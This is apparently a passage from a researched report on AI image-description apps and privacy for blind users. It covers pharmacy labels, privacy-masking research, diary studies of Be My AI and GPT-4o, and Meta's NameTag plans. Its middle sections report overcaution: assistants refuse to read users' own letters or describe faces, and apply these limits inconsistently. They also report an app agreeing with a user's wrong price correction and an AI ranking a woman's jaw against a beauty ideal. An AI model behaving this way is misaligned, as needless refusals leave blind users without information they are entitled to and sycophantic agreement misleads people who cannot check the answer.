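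A pharmacy that has the equipment to make talking labels may not be ready to use it. A CVS representative told the department that all the company's Minnesota branches could make the labels, but that staff training varied and a pharmacist might not know where the supplies were. About 60% of the pharmacies that offered talking labels could provide one on the day the patient asked. Voluntary guidance published in 2013 through the U.S. Access Board, a federal accessibility agency, recommends that blind patients wait no longer than anyone else.

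Pharmacies pay for the labels and don't charge patients extra. Pharmacies in the Minnesota survey reported average costs of about $4,000 to start, $2,500 a year after that and $3 per label. One small pharmacy had received a quote of $20,000. Another pharmacy had enrolled only about five patients in a year, which makes the cost hard to justify.

Patients may not know the labels exist, and pharmacists may not know who needs them, so low enrolment does not prove that need is low. In *Pharmaceutical Services for Visually Impaired Patients*, a study from the Qassim region of Saudi Arabia, pharmacists mostly learned of a patient's sight loss when a caregiver came along or the patient mentioned it. FOX 13 News' *ScripTalk* gives the company's own figure of more than 20,000 users across the United States. GAO put the number of blind and visually impaired Americans at about 7.4 million in 2014, though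 many can manage with large print or take no prescription medicines.

People can read braille labels without a phone, but only if they know braille. Most of the people interviewed for *Opinions of visually impaired adults on the care provided at community pharmacies* (2025) said that a pharmacy had stuck its printed label over the manufacturer's braille on a medicine box. One interviewee had a note put on file to prevent this, but it still happened when someone else collected the prescription.

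Some American states now require accessible labels. Minnesota pharmacies have had to provide large-print or braille labels at no extra cost since 1 January 2026, according to the Minnesota Department of Health. Legislators left out talking labels because they doubted that every pharmacy could provide them. An act published by the Iowa Legislature requires free accessible labels and an annually updated public list of pharmacies that offer them. When Maryland proposed similar rules, the National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA, 2025) objected to the cost for independent pharmacies.

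Minnesota's health officials recommended that everyone be able to get a label in the format they prefer, but that a rule on talking labels not add to small pharmacies' financial difficulties. They suggested grants, as in Colorado, or a central state-run service. Neither would help with cold tablets from a supermarket, because the box has no pharmacy tag. A blind shopper would still need an app or another person to read it.

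## Reading personal documents aloud

A neighbour who reads a blind person's medicine labels and post aloud learns what medicine that person takes, and may learn how much they owe or what a scan showed. Many blind people would rather have an AI read such documents, so that nobody they know hears the contents. But privacy filters target the same documents, and if software hides a bank balance from the model, the model can't read it to the user.

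Sending documents to an AI creates two risks. The company that receives a document may store it or train models on it, and the user may also send private things she did not know were in view. For example, a blind woman who photographs her medication may also upload a bank letter lying next to it. Masking the letter protects her if she is asking about the medication, but it prevents the AI from reading the letter to her if that is what she wants.

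### When the private item is the point of the photo

*VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied photos from VizWiz, an early app whose users photographed something, asked a question and got an answer from a person online. Reviewers checked 13,626 photos and marked any private content, including faces, pregnancy tests, and text on letters, screens and pill bottles. Across these and another 31,173 photos that were already public, about 12% showed something private. Text made up 58% of the private areas, and most of the rest were faces.

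The researchers then looked at the 1,403 private photos that came with a question, and judged that 62% of the questions could not be answered with the private content removed.

| Private item in the photo | Share of questions that needed it |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy test result | 98% |
| Pill bottle or box | 83% |
| Letter | 81% |
| Credit card | 75% |
| Face | About 19% |
| Licence plate | About 12% |
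| Framed picture | About 11% |

Some of these groups are small (only 20 photos showed credit cards), but the difference between documents and faces is large. A perfect filter that masked everything private would have blocked 875 questions and protected the user in the other 528 without blocking the question. Masking letters by default would usually block what the user wanted to know, while masking framed pictures rarely would.

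The true demand for help with private documents was probably higher. Gurari and colleagues point out that many blind people avoid sharing private information, and VizWiz users knew that a stranger might see their photos.

A better filter would take the question into account. Gurari and colleagues trained software to predict whether a question needed the private content, and it did much better than guessing. The wording of the question helped more than the photo, and using both worked best.

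### What blind people consider private

For *Visual Content Considered Private by People Who Are Blind*, Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 totally blind people in North America by phone in spring 2020. Participants rated their concern about 21 kinds of content from 1 ("Doesn't faze me") to 5 ("Change my behavior immediately"). They rated each kind once for a leak to the public and four times for sending it to a service, depending on whether they sent it knowingly or unknowingly and whether people or AI ran the service. The study could therefore measure concern about documents sent by accident separately from concern about those sent on purpose.

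*Privacy Concerns for Visual Assistance Technologies* (Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues, 2022), a longer analysis by the same team, found that participants' sense of privacy depended on possible harm to themselves and others, their values, and how they thought each service worked. They had little information about how the services handled their images. Of 13 companies whose privacy policies the team read, seven gave no notice that they collected users' images. None explained how long it kept images or how to delete them. Only two disclosed whether they sold visual data to third parties, and both sold it.

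Those policies predate Be My AI. Be My Eyes' later policy gave users better notice about storage and training, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants a bank statement read aloud.

Stangl et al. (2023) interviewed 16 totally blind people, who expected image-description services never to collect images with private content. Taken literally, this expectation means that a service relying on a company's servers could not read a bank letter, because the photo has to reach the server first. Only software on the user's own phone could read the letter and still meet the expectation.

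### An AI instead of a relative

In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) studied how people make this choice. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they held hour-long video interviews with 21 Americans who already used generative AI. Fourteen were totally blind and seven had some light perception. The interviews covered six situations, including checking one's appearance, sharing documents and handling other people's papers at work.

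Participants often chose AI to keep something from a particular person. One woman used to ask her sister to consult her brother-in-law about medical results, or else made another appointment. She now used Be My AI and ChatGPT to understand her mammogram report and liked doing so privately. A man used AI for utility bills because he did not want to share every detail with his family.

One participant used AI to read a tax document at night because she did not want to wake her family or show it to a volunteer. She trusted AI more than volunteers, but not more than her relatives. Another participant never used AI to read medical records and relied instead on family or on Aira's agents, who work under confidentiality agreements.

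People who used AI for privacy could also get a less reliable answer. One participant photographed a pregnancy test, and the AI reported several times that it was positive. After more photos, it reported that the test was negative. The participant was relieved, but the changing answers gave little reason to believe the last one. A sighted friend could probably have read the test at a glance, but the participant had wanted to avoid that kind of help.

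A sighted person can often tell from the envelope that a letter is private and decide where to read it. But one man who sorted his mail with Seeing AI pointed out that he would not know if a letter contained something very private when he opened it with the app.

Some participants devised their own precautions. One woman uploaded documents in several parts so that a single leak would reveal less, though this helps little if the company stores all the parts under one account. A man who worked in education kept students' grades out of Gemini while his institution discussed what to allow. Another man used Be My AI to check that his apartment number was not visible in a photo before he posted it, though the AI would see the number if it was there.

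The researchers recruited only people who used AI, so these interviews can help explain why people choose it but not how many do. The larger survey by Garg and colleagues suggests that people other than these interviewees share the preference.

### Masking only the riskiest details

Most work on filters has treated a document as one private object and covered all of it. Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blanket Masking*, built an alternative called FiG-Priv, which covers only the details most useful to an identity thief. It works in five steps:

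1. A large vision-language model finds the document, and a second tool traces its outline.
2. The software tries several rotations and keeps the one in which the text looks most readable.
3. Two text readers locate each piece of writing.
4. The large model labels each piece, for example as a name or an account number.
5. The software covers the pieces with high-risk labels in black on the original photo.

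The risk scores come from 5,906 news stories about identity theft. From these, researchers had built a network of 1,718 kinds of personal information, with an arrow from A to B if exposing A could lead to the exposure of B. A stolen letter, for example, may contain a cheque. FiG-Priv scores the network with PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages by their links. In the basic form that the paper prints:

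score(u) = d × Σ score(v) / n(v)

The sum covers every item v with an arrow to u, n(v) is the number of links v has, and d is a constant between 0 and 1. An item therefore scores highly if exposing other high-scoring items often exposes it too. FiG-Priv also gives more weight to links that appear in more stories, and sets the starting scores by how much money victims lost. Names, addresses and Social Security numbers rank near the top.

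The version the team tested covers every listed item that scores above zero, however low the score. The ranking would matter more if users could choose their own cut-off, as the researchers suggest.

Researchers tested FiG-Priv on photos from *BIV-Priv-Seg* (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,028 photos that blind people took of props such as fake medical bills. Nearly a fifth of the photos did not show the prop or showed the blank side of a page.

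| Measure | Covering the whole object | FiG-Priv |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the masking, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy in recognising the private object, average of three models | 21% | 65% |

FiG-Priv also left 26% more of the image visible and raised the share of questions that models judged answerable by about 11 percentage points. This last result is the closest to what a blind user needs, but also the weakest. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they asked each model only whether it could answer. They also chose questions they thought needed no high-risk details, whereas most VizWiz questions about private photos did need the private content.

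FiG-Priv sometimes failed to mask private information. It missed a name in the body of a letter and another on a partly visible credit card, and it handles signatures, barcodes and QR codes poorly. Because the scores measure only financial loss, it masks nothing on a pregnancy test, even though the result may be embarrassing. It took 77.5 seconds per photo on average and more than ten minutes for the slowest, and nobody has tried it in a real app yet.

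A filter would help most when a photo exposes something private by accident, such as a bank card at the edge of a photo of a recipe, but these cases may also be the hardest to detect. When Tseng and colleagues tested three other models on the same collection, the models did worst on objects that were small, inconspicuous or without text, and often failed to identify photos that contained nothing private.

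### One bank letter, masked three ways

Suppose Ms Carter asks the AI to read a letter addressed to her. The letter says that account 4471 0926 is overdrawn by $312 and that she must pay by 14 March or call a customer service number.

| Masking | What the model receives | What it can tell her |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole letter | Her account is overdrawn by $312, and she must pay by 14 March or call |
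| Full | A black rectangle beside the tablets | Something on the table is covered |
| Selective | The letter without her name, address, account number or the amount | An account is overdrawn, and the holder must pay by 14 March or call |

Selective masking is better than a black rectangle because she learns that the letter is urgent and whom to call. But it hides the $312, since FiG-Priv treats account balances as risky.

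The prop bank statements showed the same pattern. When asked whether it could identify the kind of form, one model had an average confidence of 63% with no mask, 6% with a full mask and 57% with a selective mask. For "What are the amounts?", its average confidence was 37%, 1% and 11%, respectively.

The app could tell Ms Carter that it has hidden an amount and offer to uncover it. She could then hear the $312 while her account number stayed covered. The amount alone is of little use to a thief. If she had asked about the tablets, the app could have covered the whole letter and she would have lost nothing.

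None of this protects her from a company that receives the photo before it is masked. FiG-Priv relies on a 72-billion-parameter model, far too large for an ordinary phone, so she would have to trust whoever ran the filter.

### Filters for photos sent to other people

Blind people also send photos to friends, relatives and volunteers, and may want to hide something first. In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) read descriptions of 20 sensitive photos to 20 blind and visually impaired people aged 20 to 31. Participants rated four ways of hiding the sensitive part: blurring, which the researchers compared to a voice on a bad phone line; masking, which they compared to the beep that covers private information in a recorded call; pixelation, which turns the area into coarse blocks; and replacing the area with invented background.

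For identity information, such as an open passport or a visible credit card, blurring got a median rating of 7 out of 7, masking 2.5, pixelation 2 and filling 1. Only the difference between blurring and pixelation was statistically significant. Participants also rated how comfortable they would be sharing these photos before and after applying their preferred filter:

| Recipient | Median comfort before, out of 7 | After |
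|---|---|---|
| Family | 4 | 7 |
| Friends | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Strangers | 1 | 3 |

Participants' comfort with the filters does not show that the filters are safe. The participants could not check the photos by eye, and the study did not test whether the filters hid the details or left the photos useful. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues found that people could still make out private details in documents too blurred for their software to understand. A solid mask is therefore safer for a passport number, even though participants preferred blurring.

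### Which assistants read documents

Users have reported several popular assistants reading personal papers. These examples come from the interviews by Sharma and colleagues:

| Assistant | What participants used it for |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI | Debit card numbers, rental documents, utility bills, post |
| Be My AI | A handwritten cheque, a mammogram report |
| ChatGPT | A mammogram report, utility bills |

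One woman had Seeing AI read out the numbers on two debit cards to make sure she threw away the old one. Another used it to check that a scan of her identity document looked right.

The clearest evidence of refusals still comes from GPT-4o's behaviour in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, but their count does not separate identity or financial documents from other text. Be My AI is restricted mainly by its written terms, which forbid most sharing of bank details and passports, but it still read the cheque. These reports are from 2024 and early 2025, so they do not show how often assistants refuse in late 2026.

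Refusing to read a user's own document is a poor way to protect it. The company already has the photo of Ms Carter's letter when the model declines to read it. Refusing may keep her account number out of the written chat history and discourage her from uploading the next letter. But she still needs to know what this one says, so she will probably have to show it to someone else as well.

A warning would be more useful, especially about things the user did not know were in the picture. Samson, Barazani and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models*, trained small models to recognise private content such as passports, debit cards and personal messages. About 100 example images were enough for a large improvement. They did not test the models with blind users, whose photos are often blurred or badly framed.

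### Keeping the photo on the phone

Participants in Sharma's study wanted on-device processing, in which the phone reads the document without sending the photo anywhere. The company then has no copy to store, leak or use for training, and little reason to refuse to read the document on privacy grounds. Samson's models had about two to four billion parameters, small enough to run on some recent phones. An app could use such a model to warn Ms Carter about the letter before she uploaded her photo of the tablets.

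Running the AI on the phone would probably make it less accurate, because a phone cannot run the largest models. That matters less for a clearly printed letter than for a crumpled receipt or a question about what a mammogram report means. An app could read the text on the phone and ask permission before sending anything to a larger model. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the AI runs in a sealed-off part of the device, has no network access unless the user approves it, and keeps a log of what it used.

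Users would also need to know whether their images were processed on the device. One participant owned glasses from both Envision and Meta but was not sure whether they handled camera data this way. On-device processing would not stop people nearby from overhearing. Das and colleagues include overheard screen readers among the privacy risks that blind people face, so Ms Carter would still need headphones to listen to her bank letter privately on a train.

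## What studies of everyday use found, 2024 to 2026

A refusal is only one way an image-describing app can fail a blind user. A label may be outside the photo, the model may misread it, or the useful fact may come at the end of a long description. Researchers have studied these failures through interviews and diaries, but only one study appears to have counted refusals. Its participants received about twice as many false answers as refusals.

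### Ten days with Be My AI

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study, examined how well blind people could steer Be My AI towards the answers they wanted. Eleven blind people, four of them totally blind, practised five tasks in a lab, such as finding the exit door, then used the app in their own lives for ten days. The researchers asked each person for at least 25 conversations, received between 22 and 48 from each, and interviewed everyone afterwards. They analysed 418 conversations, 55 from the lab and 363 from the ten-day diary period.

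In the diaries, users contributed a median of 10 words per conversation and the app contributed 160. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At an ordinary speaking pace, 160 words take about a minute to read aloud, though many blind people set their screen readers much faster. The longest conversation had 21 turns.

Much of the excess came from the design of Be My AI, which describes the whole photo before the user can ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. A woman looking for her TV remote wanted to hear only that it was not in the picture, so she could take the next photo sooner. Another participant imagined a "hurry button" that would shorten the answer to "no stain, it's good to go". Robinson describes a man who photographed his sausages about four times to check whether they had browned. He would rather have heard that they needed about five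 more minutes.

Participants still got what they needed within seven turns in 286 of the 363 diary conversations. They reported failure within nine turns in another 53, and the remaining 24 were long and had mixed results.

Many failures began with a photo that did not show what the user needed. One woman took three pictures of a razor's box without capturing the instructions. Another photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. The app tended to suggest better lighting or a steadier hand when the problem was that the object was partly out of frame. Extra photos solved about two-thirds of the cases in which information was missing or unreadable.

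Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues did not count refusals, and a count would be difficult because their categories group questions the model could not answer with questions it may have declined to answer. When a participant asked how deep the snow was "if you were to guess", the app avoided guessing, as it usually did with measurements. It may have been unable to judge the depth, or training may have made it too cautious to try. When several participants asked for advice about medicines, the app referred them to professionals, which the researchers thought appropriate.

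In one reported case, an app left out parts of a picture that it classed as "inappropriate". The participant, a lawyer who had lost his sight later in life, wanted it to describe everything neutrally. He started asking about details one at a time so that he did not have to rely on the app to choose what to mention.

One participant got better directions from Be My AI by telling it that she was blind and could not see the edges of the photo. It then described where the object was relative to the things around it. It is discouraging that she had to explain this to an app made for blind people.

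The study provides little evidence about how people use the app under pressure. About 93% of the diary conversations took place during leisure, and in 85% the participant was not in a hurry. This may be partly because participants had learned from the app's long answers not to use it when they were short of time.

### The study that counted refusals

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 participants put 626 questions to GPT-4o. The researchers judged that the photo contained the answer to 549 of them, and sorted the model's replies to those questions.

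| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 22.2% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

If false answers and refusals were equally harmful, false answers would account for two-thirds of the harm. In most cases the false answer is probably worse, because a user who hears a refusal knows to look elsewhere. One man boarding an aeroplane got the wrong seat number from the model, which caused confusion. A refusal would have prompted him to ask the cabin crew.

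Refusals were concentrated on a few subjects. The model declined 18% of questions about text, compared with 8% of all other questions, and it declined most requests to describe people. Someone who uses an app mainly for private letters and family photos could therefore be refused far more often than the 10.8% average, and refusals do more harm when there is nobody else the user wants to ask.

That average is also an imperfect measure of restrictions. The researchers counted any reply in which the model stated that it could not provide the information, so some of the 59 may reflect inability rather than a restriction. But the count leaves out details the model omitted without notice and any questions participants had given up asking. The figures come from a 2024 model in the researchers' own app, so they do not give the rate for Be My AI or late-2026 assistants.

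The model also applied its limits inconsistently. It transcribed a letter containing one participant's salary payments but refused to read similar details to another. It repeatedly declined to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, while two other participants easily got descriptions of their own appearance. Users cannot plan around these limits because they can't predict when the model will refuse.

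GPT-4o should have declined more questions about unreadable text and fewer about legible letters, so a lower refusal rate would not necessarily be an improvement.

### What the other studies measured

Interviews show which failures people remember, but not how often they happen. For *More Than Just Access* (2026), Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans, seven of whom used generative AI several times a day. The researchers asked about challenges as well as trust, and their findings cover errors, privacy and badly designed screens, but not refusals. This is only slight evidence that refusals were not foremost in participants' minds, because the researchers did not ask about refusals directly.

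Some participants had more basic trouble with the interface, where their screen readers encountered unlabelled text boxes and buttons. One could hear ChatGPT-style answers through the screen reader but could not find the text again to copy it. Relaxing every rule about faces would not have helped these users if they could not find the box for typing a question.

| Study | Material | Refusals | False or failed answers | Length |
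|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues | 11 users, 418 conversations | Mentioned but not counted | At least 53 of 363 diary conversations failed, for all reasons | Median of 160 words from the app and 10 from the user in the diaries |
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | 20 users, 549 answerable questions | 10.8% | 22.2% contained something false, as did 8.2% of first descriptions | Not measured; the researchers asked for one-sentence first descriptions |
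| Dey and colleagues | 19 interviews | Not discussed | Described but not counted | Not discussed |

The two failure rates in the table measure different things. A Maryland participant could report success after believing a false answer, whereas Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues checked each answer against the photo. Their figure for false answers includes both misreadings, such as a wrong dose, and inventions, so it does not show which were more common.

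Smaller and earlier studies add examples rather than rates. The six participants in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) started conversations in 45 of about 60 diary entries. The conversations averaged 3.24 messages, counting both sides, so the 21-turn exchange in Maryland was unusually long. One participant asked where some cartridges were and reported that the AI "failed spectacularly". Users surveyed for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) complained of wrong directions, poor descriptions of complicated scenes, threats to privacy and an AI that misunderstood them.

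*Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) reports on interviews with 14 Be My AI users. To help them recall their experiences, the researchers showed them a list of common uses published by Be My Eyes. A company's list of its app's common uses is unlikely to remind anyone of what the app refuses to do, so this method could easily miss restrictions.

Neither Be My Eyes nor OpenAI appears to have published a refusal rate from real use by blind people. The 2023 testers' complaints show that a restriction can matter a great deal to the people it affects, and the diary study shows that false answers were more common than refusals in one app in 2024. This evidence cannot establish whether refusals or false answers did more harm overall.

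### Catching an error without seeing the picture

The harm an error does depends partly on whether the user notices it. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier test in which blind people used a prototype to identify groceries such as cans and bags of crisps. Participants noticed only half of the prototype's mistakes, even after several attempts, perhaps because many of the packages felt alike.

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi and colleagues, 2024) describes how blind people check such tools. Participants tried a tool where mistakes would do little harm, relied on their other senses, asked sighted people selectively, and compared results from different apps. They often ran into errors with complicated layouts. The Maryland participants had the same trouble two years later, and a few accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs because they had no easy way to check them.

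Prior knowledge helps users notice errors. When Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, one participant knew the salad could not be that old. Another heard that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app agreed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that the app may not have rechecked the image, since these models tend to agree with a user's correction. An open question, such as "Where is the decimal point?", would have been a better test because it does not suggest the answer.

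Knowing the subject likewise let one of Dey's participants catch a measurement error. But people often turn to an app because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to check its answer against.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on blind people's habit of running a picture through several apps. It presents the differences between several models' descriptions to make disagreement easier to notice. A user who hears three different hair colours has a reason to doubt all three. Agreement is less informative, because models can make the same mistake.

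Users may trust follow-up answers too much because the first description was good. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 92% of first descriptions contained nothing false, but only 57% of answerable follow-up questions got a fully correct reply. On average, participants rated their trust in the information 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction 4.13. One participant gradually stopped checking the answers as her trust grew.

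*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises earlier work in which other blind people were sceptical of AI tools and their answers. Dey's participants used AI for tasks such as drafting emails but preferred a person for high-stakes questions about finances, medicine and navigation. This division is less firm in practice, since 45% of the people in Garg's survey usually or almost always relied on AI for medicine labels. Dey and colleagues also note that dividing questions by their stakes requires users to know in advance which ones will be important.

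Users have even less time to check descriptions of live video. When Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's video feature, two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when safety required it. Summarising that line of research, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues write that the technology worked for simple, still scenes but failed when users needed guidance while things were moving.

### AI as a mirror

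Many of the 2023 testers had wanted to know how they looked. At the end of that year, Be My AI would describe a person's appearance but tended not to judge anyone's attractiveness, explaining that an AI could not assess it (Bendel, 2024, *How Can Generative AI Enhance the Well-being of Blind?*). When Bendel had someone photograph him on a sofa, the app described his appearance, clothes and glasses, and commented that he seemed relaxed.

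Bendel thought the refusal gave people in photos some protection from hurtful judgements but deprived blind users of information they might want when choosing a partner. He also found the app's limits on art inconsistent. The app blocked Courbet's *L'Origine du monde*, a close-up painting of a woman's naked body, but sometimes described and sometimes blocked a nude by Goya.

The app gave opinions much more freely by the time Milagros Costabel wrote about her skincare photos for the BBC. According to *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, a summary of her article, the AI suggested that a less elongated jaw would bring her face closer to what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture". The summary does not include her questions, so she may have invited some of the criticism, although a question about her skin would not have been a request for comments on her jaw. The summary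 presents the remarks as going beyond description.

The remark is poor even as an opinion, because a standard that belongs to one culture is not objective and skincare cannot shorten a jaw. A sighted woman could look in the mirror and decide that the AI's description of her face was nonsense, but Costabel could not check it by eye.

Ordinary descriptions can also upset people, especially if they may be wrong. A 20-year-old blind man told Costabel that he had used AI to choose photos for a dating profile, but its descriptions of his hair colour and expressions did not match his own idea of them. He said this sort of thing could make a person feel insecure.

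Psychologists worry that AI judgements of blind people's appearance could contribute to anxiety and depression. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, warned that blind people can now compare themselves with descriptions of other people's photos and with "what AI might consider the perfect version of them". An app can critique every selfie in detail, unlike a friend, whose compliments are vague and usually kind.

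Some evidence suggests that blind people had been partly sheltered from this pressure. *Self-image and beauty perception among unsighted youngsters aged 12-36 years* (Nóbrega Filho, Santos and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 blind young people with 19 sighted ones. The blind group was more satisfied with its appearance and less influenced by beauty standards in the media, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to less exposure to visual media. If they are right, an AI that puts those standards into words could remove some of the protection.

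The study did not involve AI, and its groups were small and differed in education and employment, so it is far from showing that AI harms anyone's body image. Another comparison, *Female blind baseball players against gender discrimination*, found no such advantage. Visually impaired and sighted women did not differ significantly in body image, and both groups favoured an hourglass figure, so beauty ideals evidently reach women who cannot see the pictures that spread them.

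### Description without a verdict

Costabel's account is still the best argument for some restraint in describing a user's own face, but it does not justify a return to the face blurring of 2023. Sighted people see mirrors, advertisements and edited photos every day, and these make many of them unhappy, but nobody proposes to take away their mirrors. Refusing to describe a blind adult's face to her in order to protect her self-esteem would be paternalistic, particularly when the evidence of harm consists of a few interviews and a plausible theory.

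The mirror analogy also has a limit. A mirror shows a woman her jaw without comparing it with anyone else's, so the analogy supports giving her a full description but not an unrequested ranking.

Several participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted this kind of neutrality. One found it manipulative when the AI called a scene a "warm setting". She would "rather have more information than not", but did not want the app to tell her how to feel. A refusal would have taken away information she valued.

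Other users want an opinion. A Maryland participant thought it would be useful for the app to confirm that an outfit matched and then suggest that a red shirt would look better. A rule against all judgements would frustrate her. It makes more sense for the model to describe what is visible by default and give an opinion when asked. If a user asks whether she is beautiful, the model could describe her features and explain that tastes differ, without scoring her against an ideal.

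Blind participants in *More than One Step at a Time* (2025) checked their makeup with Seeing AI, Be My AI and a voice-enabled assistant from Estée Lauder, but often found the feedback too vague. They wanted to know where to blend, and one wanted feedback while she was still applying the makeup. Participants trusted feedback from friends and partners but could not always get it. They could check by touch at any time, though touch could not pick up fine detail.

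"The foundation stops in a visible line below your left ear" is also critical feedback, but it describes a mistake that the user can fix in a few seconds. If the model refused to comment on faces, she might leave the house with the line showing. Comments about her jaw, however, would worry her about something she can't fix.

Neutral wording does not solve the problem of the man with the dating profile, because the description can still get his hair colour wrong. Indoor light can make brown hair look black in a photo. If the model mentioned the dim light and suggested another picture by a window, he would have a reason to doubt the description before his own idea of how he looks.

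## Meta's plan for face recognition on smart glasses, 2025 to 2026

When Meta deleted Facebook's faceprints in 2021, it left open the possibility of matching faces on people's own devices. By early 2025 it was discussing a feature for its camera glasses that would tell wearers who was in front of them. Staff called the feature Name Tag, or NameTag. Meta had not released it by December 2026, but had planned to offer it to blind people first and had publicly cited their needs as a reason to build it.

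### A first release for blind people

The New York Times revealed the plan on 13 February 2026. According to MacRumors' summary of the story, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, Meta staff wrote in an internal memo in May 2025 that the company would offer Name Tag first to people attending a conference for the blind, and later to the general public. Meta never released it at the conference.

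If a feature carries risks, it makes sense to try it first with the people who have most to gain, so starting with blind people is not damning in itself. But Meta's staff also wrote that they would launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack the company "would have their resources focused on other concerns". This raises the suspicion that they wanted a blind audience partly to soften the reception, though none of the published quotations explains why they chose that conference.

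People involved in the plans told the newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted Name Tag to set the glasses apart from other products and make their AI assistant more useful. Meta had considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses, released in 2021, but left it out because of technical and ethical problems. The stakes are higher now, because EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* gives a starting price of $299 for Meta's newest range.

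### The code in the phone app

On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put code for NameTag into Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses, though the feature did not appear to be switched on. Horne (2026) noted in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that WIRED had traced core components to January. Meta was therefore already distributing parts of NameTag when it told the New York Times in February that it was "still thinking through options".

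The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, confirmed the findings by static analysis, which means examining an app's code without running it. Descriptions of the code by EFF and The Next Web suggest that NameTag would have worked roughly like this:

1. The glasses' camera captures a person, and the app finds the face and crops the picture around it.
2. The app converts the face into a faceprint.
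3. It looks for a match among the faceprints it has saved.
4. If it finds one, it shows a "Person recognised" alert.
5. If it doesn't, it stores the cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder for unrecognised faces.

The recognition models and databases were part of the app, so the phone could probably have done the matching itself. That would have been better for privacy than Facebook's 2018 prototype, which sent each picture to a server.

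The folder is more worrying. Presumably it would have let the wearer add a name to a face later. A blind woman who meets a new colleague at a party might welcome that, because she could add his name after the conversation instead of interrupting it to take photographs. But the app would also have kept the faces of people she never spoke to, and it is unclear for how long.

Meta removed the recognition code, the alert and the folder in an update on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. The following Monday, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, told WIRED that the feature was "purely exploratory" and that the company had made no final decision. Meta did not answer WIRED's questions about whether it had planned the removal before the story appeared, whether NameTag would return, or what had happened to any data from internal testing.

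### Friends, contacts and public accounts

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the idea in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson a month later. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that Bosworth said blind people's most common request to Meta was to know "who's in the room with me?" He added that they wanted to hear about people they already knew and were not asking for a "global central database of faces". He also mentioned veterans with brain injuries who have trouble remembering who they are talking to and how they know them.

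Bosworth defended a narrower feature than some that Meta had reportedly considered. The table compares three possible limits on whom the glasses could identify.

| Whom the glasses could name | What a blind wearer would gain | What it would mean for other people |
|---|---|---|
| People the wearer has met and saved | The names of friends and colleagues, including those who don't use Facebook or Instagram | The wearer could save a face without telling its owner |
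| The wearer's contacts on Meta's platforms | Many names without having to photograph anyone | Someone who accepted a friend request years ago could be recognised in the street |
| Anyone with a public account on a platform such as Instagram | The names of many strangers too | Any wearer could learn a stranger's name by looking at them |

The contacts option would spare a blind user the awkward work of enrolling people, but Meta would be treating an online connection as permission to identify someone. People's contacts often include former partners and colleagues they no longer speak to. Meta would also need to compute new faceprints of these contacts.

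MacRumors reports that Name Tag would not let wearers look up everyone they met. But the public-account option would still expose a potter who sells her work through a public Instagram account. Any man wearing the glasses on her train could get her name, and perhaps find the address of her next craft fair on her page. The glasses would also misidentify strangers more often as the collection of faces grew.

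The code doesn't show which option Meta had in mind. A phone can easily hold faceprints of a few hundred acquaintances, but searching all public accounts would probably require Meta's servers. Recognition on the phone therefore fits the narrower options better, although EFF described the code as a way to identify strangers.

By November Meta was saying that it neither offered nor was developing the widest option, a way to identify strangers through its glasses. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reported this in *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, an article on the company's latest safety information. The statement does not rule out a feature that recognises the wearer's friends or contacts.

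Meta also said that when a wearer asks its AI about what is in front of them, the system automatically blurs any faces and licence plates. This may explain why the glasses would not read a licence plate to Lachi, the Consumer Reports tester. It is harder to reconcile with the glasses' descriptions of facial hair, unless Meta introduced the face blur later or it missed some faces. The blur would not necessarily prevent NameTag from working, because software could compute a faceprint before blurring the picture.

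### What blind people have asked for

Meta has not published a survey supporting Bosworth's claim about the most common request, but the claim is plausible and fits what blind people told Facebook's researchers in 2018.

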